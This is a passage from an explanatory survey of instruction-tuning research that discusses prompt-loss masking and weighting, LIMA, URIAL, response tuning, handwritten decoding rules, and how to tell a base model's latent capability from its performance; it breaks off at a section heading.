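A model may also learn something new and still agree with its base model on most tokens. *ADEPT* (2025) made the same count before and after further pretraining on mathematics, which is meant to add knowledge of the subject. The base model ranked the new model's token first at 91.5 percent of positions, and 1.2 percent were shifted. That is more agreement than Lin and colleagues found after instruction tuning. Any competent model can predict most tokens in ordinary text, so even a substantial gain in knowledge may change its predictions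 for only a few of them.

Later work has made similar comparisons for reinforcement learning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that SFT shifted more tokens than a common reinforcement learning method did, and that many of the tokens SFT shifted concerned presentation. According to *Sparse but Critical* (2026), most of the tokens that reinforcement learning favored already ranked highly in the base model, even at the positions where the base and trained models' probabilities differed most.

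### Training on the prompt as well

Masking could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the lengths of the prompt and the response. With a prompt of 250 tokens and a response of 10, 96 percent of the tokens in an unmasked loss belong to the prompt. The prompt's share of the loss is probably even higher, since Chatterjee and colleagues found that base models give prompts lower probabilities than responses. In the original Alpaca data, the instruction and input together average about 20 tokens and the response about 65, so the prompt makes up only 23 percent of the text.

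A developer can also reduce the loss on prompt tokens without removing it, by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1, called the prompt loss weight. OpenAI's fine-tuning service once offered this setting, with a default of 0.01. According to its documentation, the setting could stabilize training when responses were short. OpenAI removed the setting in January 2024 without a public explanation.

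Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tested OpenAI's claim in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They tuned two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three versions of the Alpaca data at ten different prompt loss weights, for a total of 60 training runs, and scored each on thirteen tests. They found no significant relationship between the prompt loss weight and the scores for the two datasets whose responses were several times longer than their prompts.

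The weight did matter in the third dataset, where prompts were about twelve times longer than responses. Scores rose and then fell as the weight increased, and the predicted best weight was 0.24. On multiple-choice and short-answer tests, the best weight improved scores by less than two points. On two tests that required long responses, the gain was about twenty points, and the best weight was close to 1.

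The way Huerta-Enochian and Ko made this third dataset may explain much of the larger gain. They reversed most of the Alpaca examples, so that the prompt contained a response and the model had to work out which instruction had produced it. On these examples, a loss that included the prompt trained the model to write complete assistant-style responses, while a masked loss trained it only to write short instructions. Unsurprisingly, the model trained without the mask did better when it had to write at length. The result shows that a mask can exclude useful text from training, but it is weaker evidence about whether practice at writing ordinary requests helps.

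The results did not support OpenAI's explanation, because the training loss fluctuated more at small non-zero weights than at zero. Huerta-Enochian and Ko attribute the benefit mainly to less memorization and to model parameters that stay closer to the base model's. Models reproduced most of the training responses almost word for word at weights between 0 and about 0.1, and did so less at higher weights. The researchers ran each setting only once, so small differences are hard to trust.

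Shi and colleagues made a simpler comparison between a masked loss and a loss that counted the instruction and response equally and left out only the template's fixed tokens. They tuned Llama-2-7B on seven datasets. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 1.0, in percent.

| Dataset | Examples | Response only | Instruction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 4.42 | 9.78 |
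| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 5.12 | 10.10 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 36.20 | 44.15 |
| AlpaGasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 16.29 | 19.52 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 13.42 | 15.11 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 21.54 | 30.77 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.06 | 32.94 |

Including the instruction in the loss helped on six of the seven datasets and more than doubled the win rate on one. It made no real difference on LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen examples. Shi and colleagues found the largest benefits with long instructions and short responses, or with few training examples. On all seven datasets, it also raised the average score over 18 conventional language tasks, by between 0.5 and 2.5 points.

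The choice of data had a much larger effect than the loss. With a masked loss, win rates ranged from about 4 percent to 36 percent across the datasets. Including the instruction in the loss still left the two weakest datasets far below LIMA. A developer with poor data would gain more by replacing it than by removing the mask.

Shi and colleagues, like Huerta-Enochian and Ko, explain the benefit as protection against memorization. The model trained on LIMA with the unmasked loss had a higher loss on the training responses (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on responses from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). One would expect this if the loss on instructions kept the model from fitting the training responses too closely.

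They also tried to prevent memorization more directly, by penalizing the model for moving its probabilities away from the base model's. On one dataset, the penalty raised the average score on conventional tasks from 45.5 to 49.3, the base model's level. But it also lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, the later version of the test, from 2.28 percent to 0.04 percent, almost as low as the base model's. To follow instructions, the model has to change its probabilities sharply at a few positions, and the penalty evidently prevented those changes along with the harmful ones.

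### A test with 525 models

Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights, each of which could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. This gives 35 settings, excluding the one where both weights are zero. They trained each of five base models on each of three datasets with every setting, which produced 525 tuned models, and averaged each tuned model's scores on five benchmarks.

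The usual masked loss, with a prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 1, was not the best setting for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best setting for each combination scored 6.55 percent higher on average. This is a relative gain, equal to about three points on a 100-point scale.

This average is a poor estimate of what a developer would gain, because it compares the best of 35 settings with one fixed setting, and Chatterjee and colleagues appear to have picked the best using the same benchmark scores they report. Even if all 35 settings were equally good, some would score higher by chance. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of only half a point, the best of 35 would score about one point above the average setting, which is a gain of 2.4 percent at the typical score of 44.

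Most of the reported gains are about that size. The median is 2.15 percent, while six gains of 10 percent or more pull up the average. (The printed gain for Gemma-2-2B on Alpaca is 1.04 percent, but the scores beside it imply 4.1 percent. Correcting it changes little.) The six large gains are harder to attribute to chance. Some may be large because the masked run used for comparison went badly. For example, Mistral-7B scored 53.2 when tuned on Alpaca with the usual masked loss, compared with 63.7 on Tülu 2, and the best weights raised the Alpaca score to 64.0.

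The usual loss never came first in any of the 15 combinations, which is also unsurprising. If 35 settings were equally good, any one of them would have about a 65 percent chance of never coming first.

Many of the 35 settings also differ only in scale, leaving 21 distinct ratios of prompt weight to response weight. When the prompt weight is zero, for example, a response weight of 0.4 gives the usual masked loss multiplied by 0.4. Under plain gradient descent, this scaling has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, largely cancels it. For Mistral-7B on Tülu 2, the best setting had a prompt weight of zero, so its reported gain of 1.6 percent came from rescaling the same loss or from chance.

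Chatterjee and colleagues also look at each benchmark separately, which gives 75 combinations. The best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of them, which they take as strong evidence against ignoring the prompt. But only five of the 35 settings have a prompt weight of zero. If every setting were equally likely to be best, those five would be best in about 11 combinations. They were best in 32, so by this count masking the prompt did considerably better than chance.

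In a follow-up experiment, they put all 525 models through a round of preference training and scored them again. The loss weights that had been best before this round beat the usual loss by 2.44 percent, while the best weights chosen from the new scores beat it by 8.01 percent. The 2.44 percent figure is the fairer estimate because the researchers fixed those weights before they saw the new scores, though it still depends on the same benchmarks. It suggests that tuning the weights has a modest benefit, of the same order as the median gain before preference training.

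The study also reports that higher prompt weights tend to suit datasets with longer responses relative to their prompts, whereas both earlier papers found the most benefit with short responses. This apparent contradiction rests on a rank correlation of 0.5 across three datasets. That means only two of the three possible pairs are in the expected order, which is too little evidence to count against the earlier results.

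### Training on the prompt alone

In five of the 35 settings, the response weight was zero, so the models trained only on prompts. With 150,000 examples from Tülu 2, these models still outperformed their base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the smaller Alpaca and LIMA datasets, they improved mainly on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that can be checked.

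One possible reason is that training on the prompts familiarizes the model with requests and the format around them, which also affects its responses because the same weights produce them. Some prompts in instruction data also contain worked examples with answers, as Chatterjee and colleagues note, so a loss on the prompt can also train the model to answer. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

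The exception fits the account of where training has the most effect. To do well on AlpacaEval, a model needs to begin its response like an assistant and stop at a sensible point. A loss on prompts doesn't directly train either skill. MMLU and the other tests with short, checkable answers depend much less on these skills.

Models can improve even without any loss on responses, which suggests that imitating answers is not the only way they learn to follow instructions. Hewitt and colleagues trained models on responses without the instructions, and those models also followed instructions.

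### Masking in recent models

In 2026, most developers still mask the prompt. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes computing the loss only on the assistant's text, with the system and user text kept as context. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two variants trained on the same data. The loss covers every assistant turn for one variant, but only the final turn for the other, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For this reasoning variant, the developers turn each conversation into as many as five training examples, each ending at a different assistant turn, so that the loss covers more of the conversation.

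Training an agent that can call external tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, needs a further mask. In *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), the loss covers the model's reasoning and tool calls but not what the tools return. The model has to use those results, but a loss on them would train it to write them itself.

A few developers give the prompt some weight in the loss. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a Turkish model with 151 million parameters, was trained with a prompt weight of 0.2 because earlier work had reported better results than with full masking. The model's description includes no comparison of its own.

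Direct comparisons since 2025 have found that leaving the prompt out of the loss can slightly improve or slightly worsen results. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems in nine languages and tested it in five of them. The model solved 31.8 percent of the problems when the loss included the prompt and 29.7 percent when it did not. They suggest that the loss on prompts helps the model learn languages that were rare in its pretraining data.

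That explanation is plausible, since a loss on prompts in effect gives the model a little more pretraining in those languages. But the difference is about 25 problems out of 1,250. The unmasked model did better in Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu, and slightly worse in Igbo and Hausa.

Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026), in *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, found a small advantage for masking in a task where copying from the prompt is a fault. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to play film characters whose biographies appeared in the prompt. The unmasked loss also trained the model to write the biographies. After tuning, a character's lines contained a rare word from that character's biography in 2.9 percent of dialogues without masking and 2.7 percent with it. The figure was 42 percent before this tuning, so the tuning reduced copying far more than masking did. A judge model matched the lines to the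 right biography equally well for both versions in one test and slightly better for the unmasked version in three others.

However, masking even a single token can have a clear effect. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers placed an invented token throughout a model's mid-training text and set the loss to zero wherever the model had to predict it. The model could learn what the token signaled without learning to write it. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, this model was as safe as an otherwise identical one trained without the mask. Afterward, it behaved much more safely than the other model, and the researchers do not yet understand why the mask made the difference.

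## How little does it take to make a base model follow instructions?

Chatterjee and colleagues improved some models by training them on prompts alone. Other researchers have removed different parts of instruction tuning to find out how much of it a base model needs. Their experiments range from training on a thousand complete examples to applying three handwritten rules without changing the model's weights.

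### A thousand examples

Many instruction datasets in 2023 had millions of examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total, and used no preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and wrote or adapted the other 250. The requests varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

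Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of commercial assistants. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 65 percent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58 percent with Google's Bard, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57 percent of comparisons. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, their claim that nearly all of a model's knowledge and capability comes from pretraining and that later tuning mostly selects a style and format.

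More data of the same kind made little difference. Training a 7-billion-weight model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its responses, while filtering the examples for quality raised the responses' average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding a few examples of a missing kind helped a great deal. LIMA's original 1,000 examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers conversed with it. After they added 30 sample dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46.

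Zhou and colleagues warn that an unlucky random draw or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak response. Preference judgments can also favor wrong answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model tuned on the LIMA examples with one tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. On GSM8K's test problems, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model's responses more often, even though many reached the wrong answer.

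### Three examples in the prompt

Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, requires no training. It puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's request. The text consists of general instructions for an assistant and three questions with sample answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how best to torture a friend who stole money. The answers have an engaging tone and list their points where that suits the question. The answer about torture contains a refusal, the reason for it, and constructive advice.

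With only a simple template around the request, Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 out of 5 on a set of 1,000 instructions, as graded by OpenAI's models. Adding plainly written examples raised the average to 3.18, and URIAL raised it to 4.33, close to the chat version's 4.47. For Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, URIAL scored slightly higher than the developers' tuned versions. The large difference between plain and restyled examples suggests that style strongly affected the scores. Lin and colleagues still expect tuning to be necessary for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

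URIAL looks weaker on MT-Bench, a test that asks a question and then a follow-up and grades each response out of 10. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared base models using URIAL with their official tuned versions, and the tuned version had the higher average in every pair. The gap was small for Llama-2-70B (7.11 with URIAL, 7.20 tuned) and large for GPT-4 (6.50 with URIAL, 8.99 tuned). Most of the GPT-4 gap came from the follow-up questions. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, and when the researchers added some, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

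Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's apparent success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens. With these settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored about 6.5 on first turns, compared with 7.0 for the full URIAL prompt.

When Zhao and colleagues deleted the three questions and kept the answers, the same model scored 6.94, almost as high as with complete examples. Keeping only the questions lowered its score to 5.90, and pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered it to 5.04. The model didn't need examples of how a request relates to its answer, but misleading examples made its responses worse.

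### Responses without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues made the same deletion in training. In their method, response tuning, the developer replaces every instruction in the dataset with an empty string, keeps the chat template, and trains on the responses as usual. Ordinary instruction tuning trains $p(y \mid x)$, while response tuning trains only $p(y)$, so the model learns what good responses look like without being shown which request each one answers. Hewitt writes that he expected a nonsensical model and ran the experiment only to make sure the method didn't work.

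They used two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and the LIMA dataset, which had 1,030 examples after dialogues were added. They compared each model with the same base model tuned on LIMA in the ordinary way, with instructions. A win rate of 50 percent would therefore mean that removing the instructions had not made the responses worse. They used greedy decoding throughout.

On AlpacaEval, response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3 percent of comparisons, while the untuned base model won 2.4 percent. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7 and 4.7 percent. Including instructions in the training data therefore helped, but most of the improvement occurred without them.

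Hewitt and colleagues tested two ways the training data might still have revealed what to do. The template contained the words "user" and "assistant", which might have signaled that a request was coming. When they replaced these words with the letters A and B, the win rate was 41.8 percent. Some responses also began by restating the request, which would hint at the missing instruction. They used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 such responses, and OLMo-7B's win rate stayed at 43.3 percent.

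In a parallel study, *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained four newer base models on the responses from three datasets, including LIMA. Three students then rated the models' responses to 805 instructions, judging each response on its own. They found 94 percent of the base Llama-3.1-8B model's responses unacceptable. This fell to 13 percent after response tuning on LIMA, and to 7 percent after ordinary tuning on the same data. Across all four models and three datasets, the share of unacceptable responses after response tuning ranged from 2 to 18 percent.

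The instructions in the training data mattered more for detailed requests. On a test that splits each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 69 percent of the requirements after response tuning on the Alpaca data and 77 percent after ordinary tuning. One request called for keywords in brackets after each exam question, with semicolons between them. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the question and used commas.

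The instructions also mattered for refusals. An and colleagues added 500 refusals to the training responses, again without the harmful requests. The response-tuned models refused between 35 and 88 percent of harmful test requests, depending on the model and dataset, while models with ordinary tuning refused 69 to 93 percent. A model can often learn from refusals alone which requests to refuse, but a developer who needs reliable refusals has good reason to include the requests.

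The training texts don't have to be responses. An and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 1,000 excerpts from news articles in the style of a friendly assistant, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. The trained model gave sensible instructions for making a French omelette. This is weaker evidence than if the excerpts had been left in their original style.

### The ranking test

How can a model learn to answer requests from data that contain no requests? Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the base model already connects requests with suitable responses, but gives even higher probability to text that is not a response at all. They tested the first part of this idea by taking two instructions at random from the Alpaca data, each with its own response. The model passes if it gives the right response a higher probability than the other instruction's response:

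$$p(\text{right response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p(\text{other response} \mid \text{instruction})$$

Guessing would pass 50 percent of the time. Base Llama-2-7B passed 80.4 percent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4 percent. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 percent. Instruction tuning changed the models' behavior greatly without improving this ability.

A base model can pass this test and still never produce either response. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe, and consider three possible continuations with invented probabilities. Any specific text of this length is very improbable, so only the ratios between the probabilities matter.

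| Continuation | Base model | After response tuning, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A tiramisu recipe | $10^{-60}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| A biography that answers another request | $10^{-90}$ | $10^{-50}$ |
| A list of further recipe requests | $10^{-30}$ | $10^{-30}$ |

The base model passes the test, since the recipe is $10^{30}$ times as probable as the biography. But the list of requests is $10^{30}$ times as probable as the recipe, so the model writes the list. Suppose response tuning multiplies the probability of everything that looks like an assistant's response by $10^{40}$, whatever the request. The recipe is then $10^{10}$ times as probable as the list, and still $10^{30}$ times as probable as the biography. The model now answers the request, although nothing in response tuning connected tiramisu with recipes.

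In general, if training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor $g(y)$ that does not depend on the request, then

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, g(y)$$

and two responses with the same factor keep their order. Real training will not follow this formula exactly, but it shows why a model can learn to respond without learning which response belongs to which request.

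But the ranking test is easy. Two random instructions usually concern different subjects, so a model can pass by matching the response's subject to the instruction's, such as tiramisu with tiramisu. The test doesn't show that a base model ranks a good recipe above a bad one. It may also understate what the models can do, because shorter responses tend to have a higher total probability and the wrong response will sometimes be much shorter.

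### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still shows the model a broad range of good responses. Hewitt and colleagues next used five datasets, each limited to a single kind of task, so that the responses in each would be wrong for almost every request. They trained a separate model on each dataset in the ordinary way, with the requests included. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent, against the same base model tuned on LIMA.

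| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes from their names | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games from players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model trained only on poems how the US states got their names, it explained in prose that the names generally come from geographical features or early settlers. The recipe model began its answer with a hyphen, as every recipe in its training data did, and then listed states. The mathematics model wrote in the style of its training data when a request resembled a school mathematics problem. On most other requests, the only trace of that style was that it ended its answers with four hash signs and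 a number.

Many of these answers were wrong. The mathematics model wrote that Georgia was named after "the King of Georgia", and the Python model traced the name Arizona to a "Mexican word" for silver. The models now answered the question, but this training did not make their answers accurate.

The exception was the model trained on chess games, which responded to almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves. If so, the model could learn to begin with such a move whatever the request, and then the most probable continuation is the rest of a game. The chess data used the same template and end-of-sequence token as the other datasets, so training on these is not enough by itself to make a model follow instructions.

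A company that tunes a base model to write code or summarize invoices may expect it to do nothing else, but the model may act as a general chatbot when a user asks for something different. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise testing such a model for safety as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

### Three handwritten rules

Very different kinds of training make a model follow instructions, so the change they need to make may be simple. Lin and colleagues found that a tuned model and its base model agree on 77.7 percent of tokens, but that agreement does not show whether the change is simple. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95 percent of the time, yet it could be very hard to say which of its other moves to change, and how.

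They therefore tried to write the change down by hand. At each step, the base model gives every token a probability, and a short program gives every token a score. Software multiplies each probability by $e$ raised to the score and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The program has three rules:

1. The score of the end-of-sequence token rises steadily as the response gets longer, reaching 15 after 250 tokens. After 100 tokens the score is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely relative to a token that no rule affects.
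2. Fifteen tokens have fixed scores throughout the response. Some scores are negative, for symbols that occur in the chat template's markers and for words such as "I", "We" and "should", which the base model often used to refuse or hedge. Line breaks, list symbols, heading symbols and the exclamation mark get a small positive score.
3. Every token that the response already contains loses 1.5 points, which cuts its relative probability to 22 percent.

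The rules depend on the response so far but not on the request, so anything in the output that suits the request must come from the base model. At the level of single tokens, the program has the form of the factor $g(y)$. It changes which texts are likely in general without changing their connection with the request.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 percent of its comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model, about as many as after training on mathematics. Removing any rule lowered the win rate considerably:

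| Version | Win rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| All three rules | 24.4 |
| Without the fixed scores | 16.3 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 14.3 |
| Without the rising chance of stopping | 10.4 |
| No rules (base model) | 2.4 |

The three losses add up to 32 points, but the rules together gain only 22, so each rule helps more when the others are present. This makes sense because a good opening helps little if the model then repeats itself for pages. The repetition rule also resembles the penalty in URIAL's decoding settings, which may help explain why Zhao and colleagues got decent responses from a base model without examples.

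The rules take about 20 lines of Python (counting the bits needed to describe them would be more exact), so they cannot contain much knowledge about the world or about how to carry out requests. But a person chose them after seeing how the base model failed, and adjusted them on a separate set of 56 instructions. The rules show that a simple change can be enough to make a base model follow instructions, but Hewitt doubts that training on a single task teaches a model the same rules.

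### How good are the results?

With a win rate of 24 percent, the model with the rules still lost about three comparisons in four. Hewitt and colleagues print three of its outputs, chosen without regard to quality, and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, a really good answer.

The opponent was not strong either. When Shi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA, it won only 33 percent of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, a model from 2022. A model that wins a quarter of its comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model is much weaker than a commercial assistant.

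The win rate measures how often a model's answers win a comparison, not how often the model follows instructions. A model could follow every instruction and still lose every comparison because its answers were duller or less accurate. Hewitt and colleagues report that outputs typical of base models tend to win a few percent of comparisons, while models with reasonable responses win more than about 10 percent. By that rough standard, four of the five narrow datasets and the three rules made Llama-2-7B follow instructions, though not well.

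Both of their base models have about 7 billion weights and date from 2023 and early 2024. An and colleagues extended response tuning to somewhat newer models with up to 9 billion weights, but did not test narrow tasks or handwritten rules.

### Did the base models already have instruction data?

These results would be less surprising if the base models' pretraining data had already included examples of following instructions. Meta has not published Llama 2's training data, so nobody outside the company can rule this out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also tested OLMo-7B, whose data are public and whose developers state that they did not intentionally include instruction-tuning data. Response tuning worked as well on OLMo-7B as on Llama 2, and training on mathematics worked better. An and colleagues also tried response tuning on OLMo-7B, and the resulting model won 37 percent of comparisons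 with an ordinarily tuned version.

This control does not cover the three rules, which Hewitt and colleagues report only for Llama 2. It also excludes only instruction data that was added deliberately. An and colleagues suggest that models learn how requests relate to responses from ordinary web pages such as Stack Exchange threads. That would explain the results and fit the claim that ordinary pretraining teaches this relation.

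Later base models are much harder to use for such experiments, because their developers add instruction data on purpose. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the mid-training data for OLMo 2 include FLAN's instruction data and Stack Exchange questions and answers, and the largest mixture repeats both. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN data in the collection the developers drew these mixtures from, about 70 times as many as Wei and colleagues used to tune the original FLAN model.

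*Olmo 3* describes a mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens that includes 5 billion tokens of FLAN data, 1.1 billion from the dataset for Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning, and nearly 8 billion of synthetic text that demonstrates step-by-step reasoning. The Tülu 3 portion alone is about 1,500 times the size of the LIMA dataset. The developers call the result a base model only after this training, so if a few rules made Olmo 3 Base follow instructions, the experiment would provide little evidence about what ordinary web text teaches.

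Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, replaced ordinary pretraining text with instructions and answers. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates, matched the templates with web documents, and had language models fill in the templates and copy the answers mostly word for word from the documents. This produced more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. They trained models with 1.8 billion weights from scratch on these pairs alone, and trained others on the original documents for the same number of tokens.

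With 300 billion tokens of training data, the model trained on pairs scored 33.0 percent on MixEval, a collection of questions from academic tests, and the model trained on documents scored 24.0 percent. The model trained on pairs also won 63.6 percent of comparisons between the two on AlpacaEval. The main comparison did not include a model given ordinary pretraining and then a short round of instruction tuning, so it does not show how much of the advantage such a round would remove. Models trained on pairs almost always write long answers and give short ones a low probability, so Patel and colleagues consider tests that compare the probabilities of answer choices unsuitable for them.

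### How far do current base models follow instructions?

Base models differ widely, as Liu and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3-Base showed. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3-8B base model solved 97.7 percent of GSM8K math problems without worked examples, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B base model solved 86.5 percent. A Llama base model with 3 billion weights solved 56.7 percent without worked examples and 73.9 percent with them.

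These scores count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is correct, so they are a good sign of ability but a poor sign of how reliably a model responds. A model with an 18 percent chance of success on each attempt would score about 98 percent.

The same base model can also score very differently depending on the prompt and the scoring rule. An and colleagues' raters rejected 94 percent of the base Llama-3.1-8B's responses, but the same model scored 6.25 out of 10 on first turns in Zhao and colleagues' test, without any examples. The two studies used different requests and judges, but other differences probably matter too. Zhao and colleagues penalized repeated tokens during generation. An and colleagues describe no such penalty, and they instructed raters to reject responses with significant repetition or unrelated content, so a correct answer followed by rambling would have failed.

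Some researchers still assume that base models need help following instructions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether models can produce random outputs with given probabilities, and notes that base models "do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions". The researchers therefore put three worked examples in the base model's prompt and gave the tuned model only the instruction in its chat template. The examples made it less likely that they would mistake a failure to follow the instruction for an inability to produce the right probabilities.

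## What does it mean for a model to have a capability it does not show?

When researchers put three worked examples in a base model's prompt before testing it, they assume that the model may have an ability it would not show if given only an instruction. Whether this assumption makes sense depends on what it means to have an ability, and the definitions in use lead to different answers even in a simple case.

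Suppose a base model receives this problem: "A baker makes 24 rolls, sells 9 and bakes 12 more. How many rolls are there now?" The model writes three more problems about bakers instead of an answer. If the prompt starts with three solved problems, the same model works through the steps and answers 27. Did the model already have the ability to solve the problem before anyone added the examples?

### Success on the prompt as given

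The simplest definition equates a capability with success on the test as given. By that standard, the model cannot solve the baker problem when asked plainly, but it can when the prompt includes the examples. This is useful to someone who will only ever type plain questions, but it makes a capability a property of the model and the prompt together. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored from 0 to 69 percent on the same competition problems with four different prompts, and under this definition, there is no reason to call any one of those scores the model's own.

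A looser version allows repeated attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the average chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, which requires only that a correct answer be among the responses the model can realistically generate. A question is within a model's reach if the chance $p$ of solving it in one attempt is above a small threshold, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

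$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If the base model answers the baker problem correctly in 18 percent of random samples, it has the capability by this definition even without examples, although greedy decoding might never produce the correct answer.

The looser version still depends on the prompt, because $p$ does. It can also be met by guessing. A program that ignores the problem and prints a random whole number from 1 to 50 isn't doing arithmetic, but whenever the answer lies in that range, it is right 2 percent of the time, which is above the threshold. In 100 attempts, it has an 87 percent chance of being right at least once.

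### Competence and performance

Linguists have long distinguished people's knowledge of a language from their use of it. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) calls the knowledge "competence" and the use "performance". Recordings of ordinary speech are full of false starts and broken rules, even though the speakers know their grammar, because limited memory, distraction and error affect what they say. Linguists therefore have to infer what speakers know from imperfect speech.

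Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and calls the obstacles that keep an ability from showing "performance constraints". Psychologists who study infants constantly face them. For example, poor motor control hides what babies know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

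Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. This result made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

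GPT-3's results on word puzzles resemble both cases. Worked examples made it far better at removing stray characters from a word, but it still almost never restored a reversed word. This failure is weaker evidence than the one at Nim, because GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which often cover several letters. The examples made the task clear but did not give GPT-3 the letters one by one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes tokenization, prompt format and output limits among the things that can affect a model's performance.

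In the baker case, the model had the ability all along but was constrained by an unclear task until the examples clarified it. Hu and Frank (2024) found in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that constraints of this sort affect some models more than others. They tested models on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgments of grammar, each in a more demanding and a less demanding way. Models scored lower on the more demanding tests, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Giving a small and a large model the same bare question can therefore exaggerate the difference in what they know.

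A tester can sometimes get around the constraint without giving the model any examples, by reading its probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a base model that may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, but whose ranking of the possible answers still shows the relevant competence. For the baker problem, a tester could check whether "27" is more probable than "15" or "45" after the words "The answer is".

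*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) criticizes AI researchers for applying the distinction between competence and performance in only one direction. They readily suspect that a success is shallow but take failures at face value, whereas psychologists who study people are wary of both. The criticism is fair, but the paper defines competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions", and nobody has settled what those conditions are for a language model. For example, if they may include three worked examples, it is unclear whether they may also include three hundred, or a week of training.

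One of Firestone's own examples shows the problem. Many image-recognition networks classify objects by texture, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. After researchers trained networks on images in which texture did not indicate the object, the networks classified by shape and labeled such pictures as cats. Firestone concludes that the networks could already use shape and that their earlier training had never required it, but the new training may equally have given them that ability.

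### Success when the model tries

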